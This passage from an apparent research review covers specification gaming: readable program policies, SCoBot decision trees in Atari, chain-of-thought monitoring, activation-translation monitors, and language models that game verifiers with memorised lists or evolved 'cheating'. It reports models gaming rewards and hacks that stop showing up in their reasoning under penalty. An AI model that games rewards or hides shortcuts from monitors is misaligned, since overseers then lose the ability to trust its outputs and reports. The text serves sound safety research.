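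But a search that found the best program would still choose "deliver". Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often optimisation does harm in small simulated environments. They mixed randomly drawn true and proxy rewards in varying proportions and optimised the resulting proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of experiments, the true return ended below an earlier peak.

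A language of short programs is also not necessarily a small set of policies. In Karel, the gridworld from earlier, conditions such as "front is clear" are fixed, so a limit on program length leaves finitely many programs. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, use a language of if-then-else statements whose conditions are weighted sums of sensor readings. One of their programs balances a pole on a cart with the maximum score:

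```
if  -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0
then left
else right
```

The finite-set theorem doesn't cover this language, even though the program is easy to read. Its five constants can take any value, so this one template contains infinitely many programs. The cart's position also varies continuously, while both theorems assume a finite number of states. During training, the method uses a weighted blend of many programs and only gradually settles on one.

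### What a poorer language costs

The parcel robot might have a legitimate need for "put down", such as freeing its gripper to open a door. Banning deletions in GenProg, the program-repair system, would likewise have blocked some correct repairs, and it would still have allowed patches that disable a feature with an early return.

Research on program synthesis has measured both sides of this trade-off. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied tools that search for a program within a given grammar, the set of rules that defines a language. The tool proposes a program that fits the examples it has seen. A checker then either proves that the program meets a logical specification or returns an input on which it fails, and the tool adds that input to its examples. The examples act as an incomplete objective, and the logical specification as the designer's intent.

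Padhi and colleagues count the programs that fit the examples but violate the specification. They prove that enlarging the grammar never reduces this number, because every such program in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one. The theorem does not establish how likely a tool is to pick such a program, so they also ran five tools on 180 problems with six grammars, from simple equalities to full integer arithmetic. As the grammars grew, the number of failures fell and then rose.

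In one of their worked problems, the poorest grammar could not express a solution. With the next grammar, which added comparisons such as "greater than", the search found a solution in 0.32 seconds after 19 rounds of proposing and checking. With the richest grammar, it took 68 seconds and 88 rounds. The checker caught every wrong program, so the richer grammar only slowed the search. A search that relies on tests or rewards alone has no such checker and would return the wrong program.

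As a sensible compromise, the same paper proposes running the tool with several grammars in parallel and accepting the first program that passes the check. With this change, the tool tended to fail less often as the grammars grew. But the method requires a checker that tests for the intended behavior, which a designer with a faulty reward does not have.

Some tasks need a richer language. Rajabpour and colleagues designed a maze with few walls, where an agent must remember where it has been. After 21 rounds of evolution, a language model writing Python programs found breadth-first search, a standard method that keeps a queue of places to explore. After training on 20-by-20 mazes, the program solved 100-by-100 ones, although it assumes the agent can jump between distant cells. A language without a queue or something equivalent could not have expressed this solution.

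Simplifying a trained program can also remove parts it needs. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains a blend of programs and then keeps only the most likely one. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot walks to random goals, performance dropped when the method discarded the other programs, and it did not recover during the second half of training.

### Short exploits and long solutions

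Many searches are biased toward short programs, either to keep them readable or because short ones are quicker to find. Enumerative synthesis, for example, tries programs in order of size and returns the first that fits. This bias helps the designer only if the intended solution is shorter than the exploit. In the Atari game Centipede, the exploit was a program that always pressed "down, left and fire", which is about as short as a program can be.

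A preference for brevity can even bring back an exploit that the reward had ruled out. Take the repaired parcel proxy, which gives 10 points to "deliver" and 9 to "loop", and subtract one point per instruction. Counting "repeat" as an instruction, "deliver" has five and "loop" has three. The scores become

- deliver: 10 − 5 = 5
- loop: 9 − 3 = 6

so the search now picks the exploit. In general, with a charge of c per instruction, this happens when c times the difference in length exceeds the difference in proxy return. Here any charge above half a point is enough.

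Some exploits are long, however. A program that memorises test answers needs another entry for each new test, so a tight length limit restricts how many answers it can store. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent asked for a compiler wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. A length limit would have helped only if it still left room for a real compiler.

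### Less gaming or less skill?

If neural networks game their rewards more than programs written in a small language do, the reason may be that the programs are worse at optimising anything. The racing programs discussed earlier generalised to new tracks partly because they drove slowly. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search had found faster programs, those would have failed on the new tracks too.

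The parking experiment shows how easily a weak policy can be mistaken for a robust one. State-machine policies succeeded in 26% of attempts in the training conditions and 16% in tighter spaces, while neural networks fell from 86% to 18%. The state machines' success rate fell much less, but mainly because it started lower, and they did no better than the networks in the tighter spaces. However, two of the 30 state machines solved every tight space they were tested on, which none of the 15 networks did.

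Pan and colleagues provided early evidence on capability and gaming in 2022. They built faulty proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings, according to Skalse and colleagues. They also varied the agents' model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Sometimes the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. Of the four factors, action precision is the closest to a richer policy language. Because of these thresholds, a designer who sees no gaming from a weak search cannot assume that a stronger search in the same language will behave as well.

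Later tests, mostly on language models, give a mixed picture:

- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes on medical questions, with the same prompts, settings and weak automatic grader. Larger models did better according to a panel of stronger graders. But the share of newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at all three sizes.
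- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in its test environment. Visible hacking appeared only once a model could also predict what the evaluator would accept.
- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and a better reward each reduced hacking. The best combination, at 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.
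- Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents visible tests of single features and kept back tests that combined them. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but none had a gap of zero.

The last result does not necessarily contradict Pan's, because the two experiments measure different things. A weak model that tries honestly but fails to make its features work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test results therefore reflects both gaming and incompetence, and we would expect incompetence to shrink in stronger models. The gap also widened with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Longer programs offer more opportunities for gaming, but they are also harder to write.

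*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such evaluations, draws no general conclusion about scale from hacking rates across models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and tasks. The same caution applies to comparisons between programs and networks, which usually differ in even more ways.

Limiting capability can still be a reasonable choice when the reward is faulty. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. Under their conditions, an agent that fully optimises a faulty proxy does worse than a baseline policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment. For some proxies, though, an agent that optimises to a limited extent does better than the baseline. Their agent is limited by a penalty for straying from the baseline, which is different from removing instructions from its policy language.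 The theorem also shows only that a suitable limit exists, so a designer would still have to find it without being able to measure the true reward.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair test would give the program and the network the same proxy, actions, memory and inputs. Inputs alone can reverse a result. On five Karel tasks, networks that saw the whole grid scored almost nothing when moved from small grids to 100-by-100 grids. Rajabpour and colleagues let simpler networks see only what the programs could see, plus their own last action, and these networks scored perfectly on the large grids in four of the five tasks, compared with two for the programs.

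The experimenter should also train both kinds of policy on the true reward, which is possible in a simulation. If the program performs far worse than the network, its language or its search is too weak for the task, and a low rate of gaming on the proxy is weak evidence that the smaller language leaves less room for gaming. If the two perform equally well, the experimenter can train them on the proxy and compare their true returns at the same level of proxy return. Comparing them after equal training time would make the slower learner look less prone to gaming, because it has had less chance to find the exploit.

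*EvalSafetyGap* also requires researchers to state how many independent runs they made, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how they decided what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole.

With symbolic policies, the experimenter can also try to write the exploit by hand in the policy language, as Osei did for the cleaning robot. This check is hard to do with a network. If the language cannot express the exploit, the restriction itself prevents it. If it can, and the handwritten program earns more proxy reward than the one the search found, then the search missed the exploit, and a better search might find it.

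## Does a readable policy expose gaming that a neural network hides?

A readable policy should have its greatest advantage over a network in exposing faults that nobody suspected, since these are harder to find than an exploit the designer wrote by hand. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report such a fault in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents that use decision trees to play Atari games, and the tree for Pong showed that the agent was tracking the wrong object. Neural networks trained on the same game seemed to have the same fault, but the usual tool for inspecting them had not revealed it.

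### From pixels to a decision tree

The agents are known as SCoBots, short for "successive concept bottleneck agents". A concept here is a named quantity that a person can understand, such as the distance between two objects. All information has to pass through such concepts before it can affect the agent's choice of action. This happens in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames of the game into a list of objects, with properties such as class, position, size and colour.
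2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from these objects, such as their speeds and the distance between them along each axis.
3. An action selector uses the resulting numbers to choose a joystick action.

The action selector starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained on the game's reward. Delfosse and colleagues then distil it into a decision tree with VIPER, the imitation method described earlier. A person can also guide the agent by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions that seem irrelevant, or by adding rewards that refer to the concepts.

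They tested SCoBots on nine games against larger networks that work directly from the pixels. Each agent trained on 20 million frames, and the scores are averages over three training runs. Four of the games show how much the results varied:

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel network | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
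| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as the pixel networks. That conclusion depends partly on the version of the games. The same type of network averaged 13,297 points in an older version of Kangaroo with different settings. The Boxing scores also show that guidance can do harm, presumably because people sometimes delete information that the agent needs.

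### Pong: the wrong paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down opposite sides of the screen to return a ball. The designer would expect a good player to watch the ball. But when Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's decision for one moment of the game, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. In simplified form, a rule like this would be enough:

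```
opponent's paddle is higher than mine -> move up
opponent's paddle is lower than mine  -> move down
```

The rule works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide to the ball's position.

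To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and the pixel networks fell to the level of random play. Yet the networks' importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had looked sensible, with the ball and both paddles highlighted. The opponent's paddle arguably did affect the output, but the maps could not show what the network used it for. Someone looking at them would probably assume that the network tracked the opponent to hit the ball past it.

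Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the objects the agent could use. The resulting SCoBots played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In a separate experiment, they kept the opponent but added a reward for staying level with the ball, and those agents did not learn to rely on the opponent either.

Reading the tree showed which test to run. Anyone can hide the opponent from a neural network, but there are many ways to alter a game, and few people would have thought of this one without the tree. Researchers have found similar faults without a readable policy, though. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved it, the networks ignored it and still went to the end.

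The evidence about the pixel networks is less direct than the evidence about the SCoBots. The tree was copied from the small network that worked from objects, so it could only suggest what a pixel network might be doing. A pixel network's failure when the opponent is invisible doesn't prove that it was following the paddle, because a network can fail on an unfamiliar picture for other reasons. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which is a fairer test because each frame still looks normal. They cite both versions as reasons to doubt the importance maps.

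### Kangaroo: a fault in the reward

The fault in Pong is an example of goal misgeneralisation, the problem that Shah and colleagues described, rather than specification gaming as this field usually defines it. The reward was for winning points, which is what the designer wanted, and the agent did win points in the ordinary game. But it won them for the wrong reasons, so it failed when the situation changed.

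The Kangaroo result is closer to specification gaming. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. She also gets points for punching them, and the agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The unguided SCoBots came close to the human score without completing the level.

Anyone can catch an agent that never leaves the bottom floor by watching the game for a few minutes or by counting completed levels, whether its policy is a decision tree or a pixel network. Reading the tree might explain why the agent stays there.

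The repair also had little to do with the tree. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. On each floor, the agent gains reward for moving forward along the route and loses the same amount for moving back, so walking back and forth earns nothing. It also gets a smaller reward for moving upwards. With this change to the specification, the guided SCoBots completed the level every time. But the guidance also removed every action that combined a punch with a movement, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reward.

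The scores raise a further doubt about whether the agents were exploiting the reward. The guided agents, which completed the level, averaged 4,050 points against 2,777 for the unguided ones, even though Delfosse and colleagues say that punching monkeys earns more than rescuing the joey. If these are ordinary game points, as the comparison with human scores implies, the unguided agents could have earned more by doing what the designer wanted. They may have settled on punching because it earns points early and is easy to learn. The score of 13,297 in the older version shows that agents can earn far more, though we can't tell from the score alone whether those networks rescued the joey.

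An agent can game a reward added to correct its behavior, even one written in readable concepts, as happened in the game Skiing. The player has to ski downhill between pairs of flags. The game deducts points for time at every step but rewards the flags only at the end, and the unguided agents did worse than random play. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed, and the agents did much better, though their average was still below the human score.

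The reward for distance did not rule out standing still, even though it was a short formula with clear terms, written by people who knew the game and could inspect the agent's decisions.

| | Pong | Kangaroo | Skiing, first repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The agent used the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball | The reward favoured punching, or made it easier to learn | The added reward did not require movement |
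| Specification gaming? | No | Probably | Yes |
| Visible in normal play? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the tree added | The clue that led to the test | Little | Little |
| Repair | Fewer inputs | A new reward and fewer actions | Another reward |

So the study gives good evidence that a tree can expose bad reasons behind good behaviour. The evidence that a tree can expose gaming is weaker, because the gaming the study found was already visible in the behaviour. A tree would be most useful for gaming that looks like good play, such as a program that recognises a test and behaves well only then. Delfosse and colleagues did not test such a case.

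### Would the tree show every fault?

The Pong tree was easy to interpret partly because people had chosen its concepts well. They supplied the vertical distance between two objects as one of its relations, so the tree could test whether the opponent was higher than the player with a single question. Without that relation, a tree that compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold has to approximate the rule piece by piece. The height of the player's paddle ranges from 34 to 190. To follow the opponent to within about eight pixels, the tree would need to divide that range into around 20 bands, each with a different threshold for the opponent's height. A reader could easily miss the pattern in that many branches.

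Delfosse and colleagues measured how this choice affects performance. Removing the relations hurt the trees in six of the nine games but significantly affected the small neural networks in only one, because a network can compute distances itself. The set of concepts therefore limits what a tree can do as well as what its reader can see. If the set has no concept for the real cause of a decision, the tree can only show the named quantities that correlate with it.

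Whether a readable policy exposes gaming also depends on the object extractor. Delfosse and colleagues mostly used one that reads positions from the game's memory and makes almost no mistakes. A robot with a camera would need a neural network for this step, and a tree that refers to "the ball" does not show what that network classifies as a ball. They also simulated a worse extractor, which missed 5% of objects and added about three pixels of noise to their positions. The agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents used neural action selectors, so the test does not show whether trees would stay readable. The errors were also random, so the test does not cover errors that an agent could cause and exploit.

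VIPER also trains the distilled tree only to match the network's actions, so the two may rely on different inputs. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle predict the right action about equally well, so the tree might have used the paddle even if the small network had relied mainly on the ball. Because the ball flickers, the network plausibly used the paddle too, but we can't tell from the tree whether it did.

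A tree can also miss rare behaviour even when it agrees closely with its network. Suppose a tree chooses the same action as its network in 99.8% of states, and the network uses an exploit in one state out of 500. The two could disagree in exactly those states, and the tree would then contain no trace of the exploit. Distillation can also introduce faults, such as the oscillating paddle in Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree.

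VIPER's sampling rule makes the tree more likely to omit network behaviour that does not affect the proxy reward. The rule favours states where the worst action would lose the most proxy return. A cleaning robot that has finished its work might be able to either wait or knock over a vase, with no effect on its reward. VIPER gives this state no weight, so even if the network has acquired a habit of knocking over vases, training does not push the tree to copy it. The same is true of any state where the choice of action does not affect proxy return, and side effects that the designer forgot to penalise may occur in these states.

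How much this matters depends on which policy is deployed. If the designer deploys the tree, its rules determine what the agent does, and any different behavior in the discarded network is irrelevant. If the designer deploys the network and keeps the tree as an explanation, that explanation may be false wherever the two differ. SCoBots play with the tree itself, so the interpretation of the Pong agent holds. Extending it to any network requires separate evidence, such as the test with the invisible opponent.

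### Written reasoning as evidence

Importance maps are now a weak standard of comparison, because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than a large decision tree, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of gaming. But it only accompanies the network's computation, which can produce an action for reasons that don't appear in the text.

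Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured how often this happens when the reward is wrong. They trained three language models on three tasks:

- In the length task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward was for exceeding it.
- In the judging task, the model had to score two answers that people liked equally, but the reward favoured the answer from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
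- In the coding task, the model had to solve a programming problem, but the reward was for passing some of the tests and failing at least one.

The models trained on the wrong reward gamed the task in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for control models, one per task, trained on the correct reward. A monitoring model then read the task and the written reasoning, but not the final output, and judged whether the model that wrote the reasoning was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the cases in which the output gamed the task.

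In the length task, the models' reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, even when the answer was three times too long. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models mainly reason about what the prompt asks for, while training separately teaches them to produce whatever earns reward.

As in Kangaroo, some of this gaming is obvious from the behaviour. Counting the words in an answer would expose every violation of the length limit. The 18% therefore reflects what the monitor could detect from the written reasoning alone, and a monitor that also saw the outputs should do much better on some of these tasks. The biased judge is harder to catch from a single output, since preferring one answer to another is not suspicious. The monitor did worst on that task, scoring between 0.01 and 0.04, where a perfect monitor would score 1. Yan and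 Hewitt calculated the score by multiplying the share of outputs from wrongly rewarded models that the monitor flagged by the share from control models that it left alone.

Their remedy is to make the reward readable. They collect outputs that earned different rewards during training, ask a language model to describe what the reward seems to favour, and keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn reward. They then include this description in the prompt during training. The models began to write openly about the faulty reward, for example "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitoring scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method requires no prior knowledge of the fault, and a designer who reads the description might notice the problem before looking at the model's reasoning.

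Penalties can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

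If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The penalty probably caused this rise, since mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor.

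If a designer penalises decision trees that refer to the opponent's paddle, the search has to find a tree that works without it, because a tree can't use a quantity it doesn't contain, whereas a language model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it. This is probably the strongest argument for readable policies in this comparison, although the search might find another permitted quantity that carries the same information under a less obvious name.

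### Translating a network's activity

Researchers can also look inside the network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of monitoring. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the text they do write is weaker evidence of how they reached their answers.

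One of the methods translates a network's internal activity into ordinary language. As a language model processes text, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. The first turns an activation h into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone:

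h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. Anthropic judges an explanation by this closeness because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no correct description to compare the explanation with.

Anthropic's researchers used the method to look for problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Some of the method's descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so in its written reasoning. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had access to the descriptions.

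Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Distillation has a similar problem. VIPER rewards a tree for reproducing actions, and this method rewards a text for reproducing activations, so in both cases an explanation could score well and still mislead its reader. It is encouraging that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey also reports that it has been difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, whereas a small decision tree is itself a complete account of how it works.

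### The missing comparison

These results come from very different tasks. SCoBots play games with a few named objects and a small set of actions. The language models write answers and code, for which nobody has a comparable list of concepts or a decision tree that performs as well. These results therefore don't show that trees, which can explain a Pong player, could replace the monitoring of language models or would have done better than the 18% detection rate on written reasoning in the same tasks.

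None of these studies compares the methods directly. Delfosse and colleagues come closest, since they trained trees and pixel networks on the same games, but they examined the networks only through importance maps. They report a fault they found but no detection rate, so we don't know how many faults they missed. They also inspected the trees themselves, having designed the concepts, so other readers might not spot the same fault.

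A direct trial could train tree and network agents on the same faulty reward until they exploit it equally often. One group of investigators would get the tree, and another would get the network with its written reasoning, if it has any, and a tool for translating its activations. A third group would only watch the agents play, because that was enough to expose the gaming in Kangaroo. The trial would also need agents trained on a correct reward, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, to count false alarms. Readable policies can cause false alarms too. The rules that solved Hodjat's multiplexer problem looked like an exploit until the experimenters tested every input.

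## What happens when a language model writes the program?

Mutation and selection produced the rules that solved Hodjat's multiplexer problem, so nobody expected them to look like ordinary code. Language models learn from code that people wrote, and their programs usually have sensible names, a familiar layout and comments that explain each step. This makes them easier to read than most evolved programs. But a model can write familiar-looking code that doesn't solve the problem, so this appearance is weak evidence that a program works.

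In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes from across machine learning as a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection. They argue that large pretrained models have not solved the old problems with faulty objectives and can make them worse. Several experiments have measured how often such problems occur with programs and logic rules.

### Rules that only list the examples

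Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a minimal logic rule that explains the difference. In their smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A genuine rule would be:

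```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

This means that any train T goes east if it has a red car C. Capital letters stand for any object, lower-case words are names or attributes, a comma means "and", and a semicolon means "or".

The verifier applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle. It accepts the answer if every eastbound train comes out as eastbound and no westbound train does. A model can therefore pass without finding a pattern, by listing the eastbound trains, as GPT-5 Mini did in one puzzle:

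```
eastbound(train0).
eastbound(train1).
...
eastbound(train9).
```

GPT-5 wrote a list that looks more like a rule:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1); ... ; has_car(T, car10_1).
```

The rule has a variable and conditions, but "car0_1" names one particular car. The rule only identifies each eastbound train by a car that belongs to it. Someone who knows the puzzle's naming scheme for cars can see this at once, but a reader skimming a page of such rules could easily mistake it for a long, clumsy solution.

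Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to hide their shortcuts. I don't think the example shows this, because the puzzle requires a rule, and a model might write its list as a rule just to meet that requirement.

### The renaming test

To detect both kinds of list automatically, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car but leave the attributes alone:

```
original:  has_car(train0, car0).   car_color(car0, red).
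renamed:   has_car(t1, c1).         car_color(c1, red).
```

A rule about red cars works on both the original puzzle and the renamed one, while a list of train names fails on the renamed puzzle, which has no train0. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one. The test requires only the model's answer, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models whose internal workings and full reasoning they cannot see.

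They ran it on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The results for the 250 puzzles in the hardest five levels show how much the original verifier could overstate performance. The last column adds the genuine solutions and the shortcuts to give the score that the original verifier would report.

| Model | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts | Score from the original verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
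| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The original verifier would rank GPT-5 Nano first, although it solved almost none of these puzzles.

Across all models, Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 Nano produced about three quarters of them, so the totals mostly reflect one small model. But GPT-5 Mini also took more shortcuts in the later levels, and its count rose with reasoning effort, from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The extra reasoning also raised the share of genuine solutions on the hardest levels from 8% to 44%.

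Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines the reward. The eight models that they classify as lacking this training produced no shortcuts. The classification is partly a guess, because OpenAI does not publish how it trains its models. Two OLMo-3 models, whose training is public, also produced no shortcuts despite having had this training, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, produced 13.

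The renaming test also has a gap. A model could describe each eastbound train by its attributes, for example "has a short red car and a long blue one", and join the descriptions with "or". This list of examples would survive renaming because the attributes stay the same. Testing the rule on new trains would catch most such lists. Helff and colleagues tested only train puzzles and leave open whether models take similar shortcuts in other kinds of reasoning.

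### When does training teach the exploit?

Commercial models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the original verifier and the other from the verifier with renaming. The maximum reward was 10.

With the original verifier, the model's scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original puzzles kept rising while its score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the faulty verifier caused the shortcuts in that experiment, though the comparison covers only two runs of a small model.

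A later study found much less harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. Some runs used each task's original tests, about three on average, and others used a stricter set of about 105. After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower on new problems than the one trained on the stricter tests, and a difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

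The weak tests rewarded wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But the share of wrong programs that earned reward was already at its usual level in the first few steps and never grew. The untrained model made the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong, so failing a stricter test does not by itself prove that a program has a bug.

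The two results are probably compatible. In the train puzzles, the same trick works every time, so each success makes the model more likely to use it again. But the gaps in the Python tests differ from task to task, so a wrong program that passes one set of tests doesn't help the model pass the next.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access policies, which are short lists of rules that allow or block a request. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so they could compute exactly which features mattered for each decision. This gave them a true reward to compare with several faulty ones.

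One faulty verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three mattered. Its proxy reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871. As in the train puzzles, the model could use the same trick on every task.

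Another verifier, which checked only the decision, soon gave every answer full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Random errors made training less effective. Faults that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did no harm. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher and whether it was too generous. These measurements, together with a short trial of how quickly the reward reached its maximum, predicted the kind of failure. The padding verifier did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict.

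### AlphaEvolve and leaky verifiers

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs much as genetic programming does, but a language model makes the changes. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

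Georgiev and colleagues also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up. Some verifiers checked only a limited number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere. For example, if a function has to be positive, a program can pass with one that is positive at every point tested but negative in between. The system also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models. They respond with general advice to design evaluators carefully.

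The mathematicians had a much stronger check for one problem. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds certain small sets of points, called Kakeya sets, in three dimensions. The program was scored on a limited number of primes, but a second AI system produced a proof that covered infinitely many. A third translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The four-dimensional version was too hard for the third system, and the mathematicians checked that proof themselves.

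Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives more detail about repairs. One of his tasks for AlphaEvolve was to reconstruct a network of points and links from a set of "cards", each showing the network with a different point removed. The points are supposed to be unlabelled. If they appeared in the same order on every card, a program could match them up by position without solving the real problem. Bérczi made four changes to prevent this and other exploits:

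- He shuffled the points on each card independently.
- He tested each network with several different shuffles, five in the final version for planar networks, and counted only the worst result.
- He saved the cases that programs failed and used them again in later rounds.
- He replaced a quick fingerprint for comparing networks, which can give two different networks the same value, with an exact comparison, at least for the smaller networks.

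The shuffling works like the renaming test, except that it is part of the score from the start, so programs that depend on the labels gain no advantage in the search. The final programs reconstructed all 1,420 test networks of one type and all 896 of another. Bérczi could also restate the programs' methods as ordinary mathematics, which would have been hard with a table of memorised answers.

Another of his experiments shows that a perfect score can mean very little. The program was given Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Each square is either even or odd, and the program had to change it into one of the opposite type. The evaluator also measured whether the squares on which the program failed were all of one type, and the program got the best possible result for all five grid sizes. For four of those sizes, however, it had failed on only one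 square, so its failures were necessarily all of one type.

The evolved program also had a rarely used step that leaves the type unchanged, which Bérczi calls "sabotage". By making the program fail occasionally, this step makes it more likely that there will be a failure to measure. Bérczi does not say whether the search kept the step for that reason, but someone reading the code can find this kind of clue.

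### Sakana's fast kernels

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The system used language models and evolutionary search to make kernels faster, and Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. It also published the kernels in a dataset it called "verified".

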